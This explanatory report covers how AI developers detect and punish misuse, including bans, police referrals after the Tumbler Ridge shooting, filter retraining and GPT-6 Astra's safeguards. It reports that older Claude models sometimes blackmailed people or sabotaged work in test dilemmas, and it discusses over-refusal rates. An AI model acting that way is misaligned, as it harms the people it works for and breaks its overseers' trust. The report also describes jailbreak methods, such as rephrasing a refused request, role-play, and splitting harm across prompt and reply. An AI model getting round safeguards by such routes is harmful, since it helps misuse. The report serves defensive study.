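| Restriction | Repeated or serious flags | Refusals of legitimate requests |
| Ban | A confirmed breach | Loss of access and of work stored in the account |
| Sharing technical details with other companies | Good reason to think the details belong to the offender | Several companies may block the same innocent person |
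| Telling a victim | An identifiable target and a credible threat | Needless fear |
| Police referral | A credible danger to someone | Questioning, a search or an arrest |

### Warnings, restrictions and bans

A warning may be enough for someone who broke a rule by accident, but it also tells a determined offender that they are being monitored. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sometimes warns users before taking further action, and its EU figures count these warnings as suspensions. Readers who don't know this will overestimate how many people lost access.

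Restrictions, such as the stricter filters that Anthropic applies to repeat offenders, let a company act before it is certain that someone is misusing the model. An innocent user may not realise they have been restricted and may think the model has got worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns. Such notices help offenders work out what triggered the restriction, but users need to know about a decision to challenge it.

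Bans need firm evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's past behaviour. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal.

A ban doesn't undo what the user has already built. anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report in which a surveillance system ran entirely on a local model. Anthropic banned the user's account but couldn't switch the system off.

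### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed and 0.4% of all bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that in the second half of 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed. The share of appeals that succeeded may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more lenient, or because different kinds of users were appealing.

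These percentages don't measure the rate of wrongful bans, because about 96.5% of the accounts banned in 2026 never appealed. If all the unappealed bans were correct, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total was about 1.2 million. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to. But some innocent users will have given up or moved to another company's model.

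### Telling other companies

A banned user can go to a competitor, so the company that caught them may share technical indicators. Anthropic did this in some of its surveillance cases, where the operation extended beyond Claude. OpenAI (2025) lists two industry groups among its partners: the Frontier Model Forum, where AI developers cooperate on safety, and the Tech Coalition, where technology companies work together against online child abuse.

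Sharing can expose misuse, as a lead from Meta did in the No Bell case, but it also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly connects someone to a fraud ring and others act on its word, that person could lose access to several services and would have to appeal to each one. Indicators also go out of date. An internet address that a criminal used in March may belong to a different customer in April. A company that receives an indicator can avoid most of these errors by treating it as a reason to investigate and banning only on evidence from its own records.

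### When companies contact the police

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079, and 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. A match is strong evidence of what the file contains, so the company doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

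The risk of violence is much harder to judge, because the company has to predict what someone will do from what they typed. Novelists, frightened people and people who are merely angry also write about killing.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her chats described gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. TechCrunch, citing The Wall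 Street Journal, reports that staff had debated whether to contact the police.

Police allege that Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 on 10 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In the police account given in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, she shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide.

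OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and reported it to the police too.

### Detection, judgment and enforcement

OpenAI's software flagged the first account from among those of hundreds of millions of users, and a person reviewed it. The second account went undetected because OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not connect it to the first.

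The decision not to call the police was a matter of judgment. The reviewers may have misapplied the threshold, or they may have correctly applied a threshold that was too high. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria, which supports the second explanation. For months, outsiders could not check this because OpenAI did not release the conversations.

The ban failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Even a ban that works is a weak response to someone who may be planning violence. It takes away a tool and the company's best view of what the person is thinking, but it doesn't affect their access to a gun.

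OpenAI wrote in its letter to the minister that it had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts several months earlier, probably before the shooting. Yet nobody at the company referred the account until after the shooting. When a company lowers its referral threshold, it could re-examine the cases it closed under the old one, starting with people it banned for violence. There would be far fewer of these than new flags, and reviewers would already have notes on them.

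A referral might not have prevented the attack. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Local police already knew that Van Rootselaar was unstable, because officers had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. They would have learned about the chats from a referral, but they would still have had to decide whether the chats gave them grounds to act.

### What OpenAI changed

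The old threshold required signs of credible and imminent planning. OpenAI now looks for a credible and imminent risk, even if the user has not mentioned a target, method or time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the score at which software flags possible violence. The point of contact addresses delays after a decision to refer a user to police, but such a delay was not the problem in June 2025. Better detection of returning users directly addresses the problem of the second account.

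In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for not mentioning the town in a post about violence that it published a few days later.

### The lawsuits

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims after a second group joined in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new cases on OpenAI leaving mediation.

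British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that reviewers recommended telling the RCMP but company leaders overruled them. The province also claims that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested either allegation. OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records, and a week before the province sued, it had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

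In a column for the South Korean news site iNews24, the lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026) writes that OpenAI admits it banned the account and did not tell the police, but denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Jung also points out that OpenAI set its own threshold, so a case falling below it does not settle whether the company had a legal duty to report.

In early December, a judge refused to keep all the shooter's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. Days later, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has held that an AI company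 has a duty to warn the police.

The comparison with a psychotherapist helps OpenAI in one way, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer has only text. It helps less once the company has singled out an account and had people assess the danger, because the practical difference from a therapist is then much smaller than one would expect from the number of ChatGPT users.

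OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* covers the plaintiffs' 90-page account of the conversations, which differs from OpenAI's. If OpenAI's count is right, safety training was working at least part of the time, but each refusal was also a warning sign. At least some of these exchanges must have taken place after OpenAI closed the shooter's first account, because it says she complained about ChatGPT updates from late 2025, which came after the ban.

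Jung warns that in cases like this, a company that looks for danger may face more liability than one that never looks, because it can no longer say it didn't know. A court could reduce this incentive not to look by asking whether the company reviewed the case competently and recorded its reasons, instead of holding it responsible for every attacker it had flagged.

### Who else a lower threshold reports

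A lower threshold also means reporting more harmless people to the police. In an invented example, reviewers read 10,000 accounts with violent conversations, and the owners of ten will go on to attack someone. With a high threshold, the reviewers refer 100 accounts, including five of the ten. With a lower one, they refer 1,000, including eight. The lower threshold gives the police a chance to stop three more attackers, but the reviewers also report 897 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or about 300 for each extra attacker.

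Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. Quiet visits to 300 homes may be justified by a chance to stop a school shooting, but sending armed officers to those homes could get somebody killed. In some countries, a report about political anger could put the user in danger from the police.

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other law enforcement agencies, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Governments sent it 28 emergency requests for data in the first half of the year. The number of referrals is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that OpenAI does not report everyone who writes about violence. But OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. People outside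 the company also can't tell from the total how many referrals were mistakes.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of the two news reports it cited is about a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what he was responding to, which might matter a lot if he claimed to be writing fiction.

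The referral in this case may have saved a child's life or led to a man being wrongly jailed, and only a trial is likely to settle which. The case also shows how much a referral can harm someone before a trial. A banned user can appeal to OpenAI, but the company's published policy describes no appeal against a police referral. After a referral, police who want more of the user's data need valid legal process, unless OpenAI believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

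Better review would make it easier to identify attackers without reporting innocent people, but it takes staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages. If OpenAI lowered the threshold without adding reviewers, each case would get less attention, and the cases would be harder to judge. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. To help readers assess this trade-off, the reports would need to give the number of referrals and how many the police considered credible.

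### Warning the people at risk

A person or company at risk may be able to act faster than the police. A company whose network is under attack, for example, can change its passwords the day it is warned. Anthropic notified affected organisations while it was still investigating the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. OpenAI may also alert parents whose account is linked to their teenager's if software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but it doesn't show them the conversation.

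People targeted by governments are harder to reach. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) examines the surveillance cases that Anthropic published in September. Transnational repression is a government's attempt to intimidate or silence its critics abroad. The researchers, who work with the Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, want AI companies to treat it as a separate category of threat, tell those affected, improve detection and refusals, and preserve evidence.

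Apple and Google already warn people whom they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. CyberScoop reported that Apple promised to notify affected users whenever it finds activity consistent with state-sponsored spyware. But Apple is warning its own customers, while a dissident whom somebody profiles with Claude may never have used Claude. Anthropic may therefore know the person's name but have no safe way to contact them. For this reason, the Citizen Lab researchers propose warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand.

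A company can use a community warning to reach people whose names it doesn't know, but they won't learn from it how much danger each of them is in. That could add to the fear the surveillance was meant to create. In their earlier interviews, the researchers found that such threats lead people to censor themselves and withdraw from activism. Readers can do something about the threat if the warning describes the method, such as fake accounts joining a particular kind of chat group.

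Sometimes a company knows the names of the people targeted. In one of Anthropic's domestic surveillance cases, Claude refused to write a report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten civilians. Warning those ten directly would be more useful than a general announcement, but it could endanger them if their government reads their messages. A company may therefore need to send the warning through a human rights group they trust.

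In another case, the operators had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had used the accounts against anyone before it banned the operators. There was nobody in particular to warn, but publishing the details still helps communities watch for the same approach.

Victims may need evidence years after a ban to sue, seek asylum or prove that a government was following them, and by then the company may have deleted the records. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years. According to Anthropic's report on government requests, US agencies can ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they obtain a court order or other legal demand, and it received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025. The country where victims live could make such a request if it knew about the case, but victims cannot expect one from the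 government spying on them.

Keeping the records longer would put the victims' privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a sealed copy only for confirmed cases and let only a court or an agreed investigator open it. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals.

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, both require AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither requirement is mainly about misuse by one person. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirement.

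| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power |
| Incidents covered | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breaches | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
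| First report due | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (10 for a death) | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

Misuse by one person can fall under the EU rules if it leads to serious harm and the company finds, or reasonably suspects, that its model helped cause that harm. A death can count even if the model contributed only indirectly. If a killer got important help from a chatbot, there would be a good argument for reporting the case. The Tumbler Ridge case is less clear, because the two sides dispute what ChatGPT contributed and the deaths happened outside the EU.

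SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Ordinary fraud does not meet that definition, and neither does a shooting by someone who had talked to a chatbot, however many people die.

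Neither rule would have required OpenAI to report the account it banned in June 2025, even if both had already applied. The EU duty begins once harm has occurred, and SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet its narrow definition. When a company's monitoring finds someone who may be about to hurt people, these rules let the company decide whether to call the police.

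## Using what is found to change models, filters and tests

A ban stops one account, but other people may be using the same method. If a developer can work out why the misuse got through, it can change its filters, its model or its tests so that the method stops working for everyone.

### From one case to a general fix

The Chinese security company Sangfor sells a filter that screens requests to other companies' chatbots and the replies they give. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the company has updated this filter since April 2026. Sangfor often hears about gaps from customers. A bank might report, for example, that its chatbot is getting requests for help with gambling and that the filter lets them through. An update then follows these steps:

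1. **Describe the pattern.** Staff confirm that the requests are harmful, describe what they have in common and supply at least 30 examples.
2. **Create varied examples.** Language models write about 2,000 more harmful requests, covering different games and ways of asking.
3. **Create harmless near-matches.** The models also write about 2,000 acceptable requests on the same subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. Otherwise the filter might learn to block any mention of poker.
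4. **Update the filter.** Software runs the current filter on the new examples. It keeps all those that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones, and trains a new filter on these and on examples from earlier updates.
5. **Test for missed misuse and needless blocks.** The new filter must reach an F1 score of 95% on the new pattern and lose no more than five points on any earlier one.
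6. **Watch live traffic.** Monitoring continues after release, in case the pattern returns in another form.

The filter Sangfor used in March caught 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. For jailbreaks based on role-play, the March filter caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, so a test that counted only missed misuse would have shown almost nothing wrong. The update cut this false-positive rate to 1.7%.

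The easier examples were important. When Ming and colleagues left them out of the gambling update, the new filter caught only 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones.

The five-point rule compares each filter only with the one before, so a filter could lose almost five points on an old pattern at every update and still pass. In practice, Sangfor's score on its earliest new pattern, prompts rewritten in classical Chinese, fell only from 96.7% to 96.2% over five further updates. Comparing each filter with the best past score would still be safer.

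Between April and June, the system handled 14 of 15 new patterns. Staff took over the last one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice. A pattern counted as handled when the new filter passed its tests, which doesn't show that anyone stopped trying. One of the patterns was "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", so the same process can train a filter to block political claims as easily as fraud.

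If flags fall after an update, people may have given up, moved to another company's model, or found wording that the monitor doesn't recognise. The developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the updated filter to check whether the misuse has returned. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for working jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, which could reveal a failed fix even when its own flags have dropped.

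### Rapid Response and its successors

*Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer can retrain a filter to stop most attacks of a given type after catching a single example. Retraining worked best of the five methods tested. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well against familiar attacks, but they lost much more of their effect when the attacks were altered, for example by hiding the request with a different code or cover story.

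The retrained filter depended heavily on a language model's imitations of each caught example. Without them, about 12% of familiar and altered attacks combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the model attempted 1,000 imitations for each strategy.

The experiment was less informative about needless refusals. Peng and colleagues measured these on a set of ChatGPT conversations that others had already filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A filter could do well on this set and still block a security trainer who asks how a scam works.

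Later systems have automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that automatically detects unfamiliar prompts and learns from them, with little loss of accuracy on familiar ones. But it can learn only from prompts that look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's new patterns, its F1 score was 94% on classical Chinese jailbreaks but only 19% on territorial misinformation. The misinformation prompts read like ordinary text and never triggered the detector.

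*GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds material from outside the service. Its software periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, so it can prepare for attacks that none of the service's users have tried. But it chooses datasets partly by popularity, and methods that criminals keep to themselves won't be in a popular dataset.

Sangfor's updates take 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Its staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each pattern, because they labelled the examples by hand.

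### Choosing between a ban, a filter and retraining

| Response | How quickly it works | Whom it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | At once | One account | New accounts, and other people using the same method |
| Stricter behaviour for flagged accounts | At once, if the developer has trained it in advance | Accounts that the developer considers high-risk | Accounts that nobody has flagged |
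| Filter update | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor, often 1 to 10 days at Anthropic | Everyone whose requests go through the filter | Customers with an exemption from the filter |
| Retraining the model | Usually slowest, because the developer must retest the whole model | Everyone who uses the new version | Older versions that remain available |

A developer can respond to the same case in several ways, for example by banning the account today, updating the filter next week and adding examples to the next model's training. Anthropic says its choice of response depends on how widely known a jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

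Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 to help rank the severity of jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to an attacker's existing tools, works on more tasks, or is easier to find and use. The rating can change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects that flaw.

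More training examples can't fix every fault. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how testers defeated an earlier Anthropic system that checked prompts and replies separately, by making each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, which takes about 50% more computation.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system. They found two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, where the old rate would have produced about four. That difference could easily be due to chance. A later version of the new design had five in 569,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced about 11, which makes a real improvement more likely.

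Anthropic's researchers found that ordinary software bugs can act as jailbreaks, for instance when a classifier never receives part of a conversation. Because the classifier isn't the problem in such cases, retraining it would waste time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes after the study of 832 banned accounts. They say it was also developing ways to detect attacks in which Claude carries out many steps by itself and decides where to go next in a victim's network. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks requests for ransomware and mass data theft in real time.

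Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals keep using its models for riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. This seems better than adding another classifier, because a defender and a criminal may send the same prompt. Anthropic gives no detection rates from before and after the changes, so the study shows how the company used its findings but not how much that helped.

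Tests of OpenAI's similar programme show how much legitimate work can depend on such access. With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved proving a software flaw was exploitable, compared with 2.4% without it (OpenAI, 2026). Defenders do this work to decide which flaws to fix first.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra with a stricter setting for users flagged as potentially high-risk. In cybersecurity, this setting rules out most of the dual-use help Astra normally gives. OpenAI also trained a stricter setting for biology. Its monitors also take in more context for high-risk users, which should help detect misuse spread over several conversations (OpenAI, 2026).

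Changing the model's behaviour for a single account combines some advantages of retraining and bans. OpenAI did the slow training before release, so it can now restrict one account without affecting anyone else. But it can switch on only the limits it trained in advance, and a user can escape them by opening an account that OpenAI doesn't link to the old one. Security researchers are also among the people most likely to be flagged by mistake. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and may invite such users to apply for vetted access.

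OpenAI uses past conversations in its training and tests too. It builds simulated hacking tasks from real cybersecurity traffic, and it tests its misuse monitors partly on conversations that its investigators want them to catch. For biology, it trained Astra on a mix of real and artificial examples. This made Astra safer than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

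| OpenAI's biology tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response to a severe request | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe response to a dual-use request | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Needless refusal of a harmless request | 1.1% | 2.2% |

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests when it tested the models with their safeguards. The share refused rose from 1% to 4.7%, while the share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%.

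Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many harmless requests there are for each harmful one. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 to 1 and OpenAI's test rates hold in real use. Astra refuses 11 more of every 1,000 harmless requests than Sol does, and is 5.5 percentage points less likely to respond unsafely to a severe request. That is 200 extra refusals for each unsafe response prevented. Most people would probably accept this to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a minor breach of the rules.

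### Fixing only the case someone has seen

A model can pass a test because its developer trained it on similar cases, and still fail elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Claude's own conduct rather than in misuse by users. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work to reach a goal.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas. Examples that only showed the AI behaving well reduced its misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for its behavior reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that used other situations. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas,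 worked as well on the test and better in the audits.

This is only indirect evidence about misuse, and Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a problem as narrow as a specific jailbreak. But if the jailbreak is a symptom of a broader weakness, the developer fixes only that example, and the test no longer detects the weakness.

Tests built from past failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each fails on its own random 10% of prompts. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI's comparison of cybersecurity jailbreaks has some of this problem. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, but the prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models.

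OpenAI checked whether Astra had learned more than its training examples by taking half of the test prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to create training data. Developers can similarly keep whole patterns of misuse out of training. If investigators find five versions of a scam, the developer could train on four and test on the fifth. Splitting all the messages at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, making the test too easy.

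Sangfor's final filter passed a version of this check, with F1 scores of 92% to 97% on three published attacks that resembled the new jailbreak patterns but were not used to train it.

### Learning only from people who were caught

The cases a developer learns from overrepresent careless attackers, just as published cases do. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 800 carelessly and 200 carefully, and a monitor catches half of the careless users and 5% of the careful ones. The developer then has 400 careless cases and ten careful ones. Careful users make up 20% of the people misusing the model but about 2% of the cases available for training.

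If the developer retrains the monitor on those cases, it might catch 90% of careless users and still only 5% of careful ones. Overall recall would then rise from 41% to 73%. But a test built from the caught cases would overestimate recall at nearly 90%, and careful users would make up an even smaller share of the next set of cases.

The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied have a similar imbalance. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move through a victim's network, which was the clearest sign of high risk. If a classifier were trained on these accounts unweighted, the training data would contain about ten examples of malware development for each example of network movement. Anthropic could give the rarer cases more weight, but it can't do that for attackers it never caught, or for accounts it left out because it knew too little about them.

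Looking for unfamiliar traffic helps to fill the gap. Sangfor turns each conversation into an embedding, x, and compares it with the ten most similar training examples, x₁ to x₁₀:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity of x and xᵢ)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they diverge, so a high novelty score means that the filter's training data contained nothing like the conversation. Software groups the most unusual conversations, and staff review any group that reaches 30 conversations. This can reveal a new kind of harm that the filter didn't flag, but a careful user working alone won't produce enough conversations to trigger a review.

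If a filter learns automatically from live traffic, attackers could also send misleading examples to teach it to allow harmful requests or block innocent ones. Ming and colleagues cite this as a reason for having a person confirm each new pattern.

If a developer uses the same cases to train its model, filter and monitor, all three may miss the same people. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely. Using different cases for each safeguard would help further but leave fewer for each, and serious cases are already scarce.

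## How monitoring combines with red-teaming and expert testing

How much a developer needs post hoc monitoring depends on what its other safeguards miss. The table compares monitoring with the other main measures against misuse.

| Measure | Evidence it uses | When it takes effect | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | The model's results on specialist tasks, often with refusals switched off | Before release, when the developer decides what to release and to whom | Skills that no test covers |
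| Training-time safety | Example requests, then the wording of the current conversation | As the model replies | A harmful purpose that the user hides |
| Real-time safeguards | The current request and reply, and sometimes the model's internal signals | Before the user gets the full reply | Harmless-looking parts of a harmful project |
| External red-teaming | The testers' own attempts to get past the safeguards | When the developer fixes what they find | Methods that the testers lack the time, access or imagination to try |
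| Post hoc monitoring | Records of real use, from one account or many | Minutes to months after the reply | Harm from a single reply, and use that leaves no record |

Expert testing estimates how much harm people could do if the safeguards failed, and red-teaming estimates how easily the safeguards fail. Neither prevents misuse by itself, but a developer needs both estimates to decide how strong its refusals, filters and monitoring have to be.

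### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four weeks earlier, it had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach this level. It said it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen its protections.

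The table shows who tested each part of those protections, according to OpenAI.

| What they tested | Who tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology skills | OpenAI and SecureBio | Above OpenAI's expert-based thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory problem-solving |
| Hacking skills | OpenAI and Irregular, a security company | 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on attacking real software and hardware solved, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol; none of the seven hardest solved |
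| Refusals alone | OpenAI | 97.3% of jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology refused, and 91.5% on cybersecurity |
| Refusals and filters together | OpenAI, SecureBio and four private red-teaming firms | 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful requests refused; no serious jailbreak found by the four firms |
| Offline detection and account enforcement | No outside tester named | No detection rate published |

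Safety training can distort expert testing by making a model's refusals look like a lack of knowledge. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between 63% and 90%.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result. They gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and deliberately offered no advice. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The two results don't contradict each other, because the targets and conditions differed. But an outside test that finds nothing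 may not show everything the model can do.

In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about one reply getting past one safeguard and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make the whole project difficult. That reasoning is weaker when a model can do most of the work in under two days after a single instruction, as in the browser attack, because investigators have much less time to notice the misuse.

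A high refusal rate per prompt doesn't mean that safety training stops the same share of attackers, because an attacker can send many prompts. Astra complied with 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreak prompts. If an attacker sent ten prompts that each had this chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and filters may block some of the replies, so this is only an illustration. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI also runs a test in which attackers adapt over several turns and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

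The real-time safeguards begin with a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then compares the replies with OpenAI's policy and blocks those it rates as high-risk. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds activation probes. If these suggest that Astra is about to produce something harmful, the reply pauses while another model checks it. Even with safeguards on, Astra gave a substantive answer to about 17% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Some of those answers may not have been dangerous, since SecureBio had noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in risk.

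The four private firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't. They found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the task. OpenAI found some jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and added protections against them. Its automated attackers had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. OpenAI doesn't say how long the outside firms worked, so it's hard to know how reassuring their result is.

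OpenAI lists "offline detection" as one of Astra's layers but says much less about it. Accounts that reach set risk levels may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who can look for signs such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. Companies that build apps on the API can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole app. This helps with users hidden behind a shared account, but only if the app company supplies the identifiers.

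Outsiders can't tell from any of this how much misuse the reviews catch, or how soon. OpenAI says it left details useful to attackers out of the public version of its safeguards report. That is a good reason to keep thresholds secret, but OpenAI could publish an overall detection rate or a typical delay without helping anyone evade the system.

### How Anthropic protects Claude Fable

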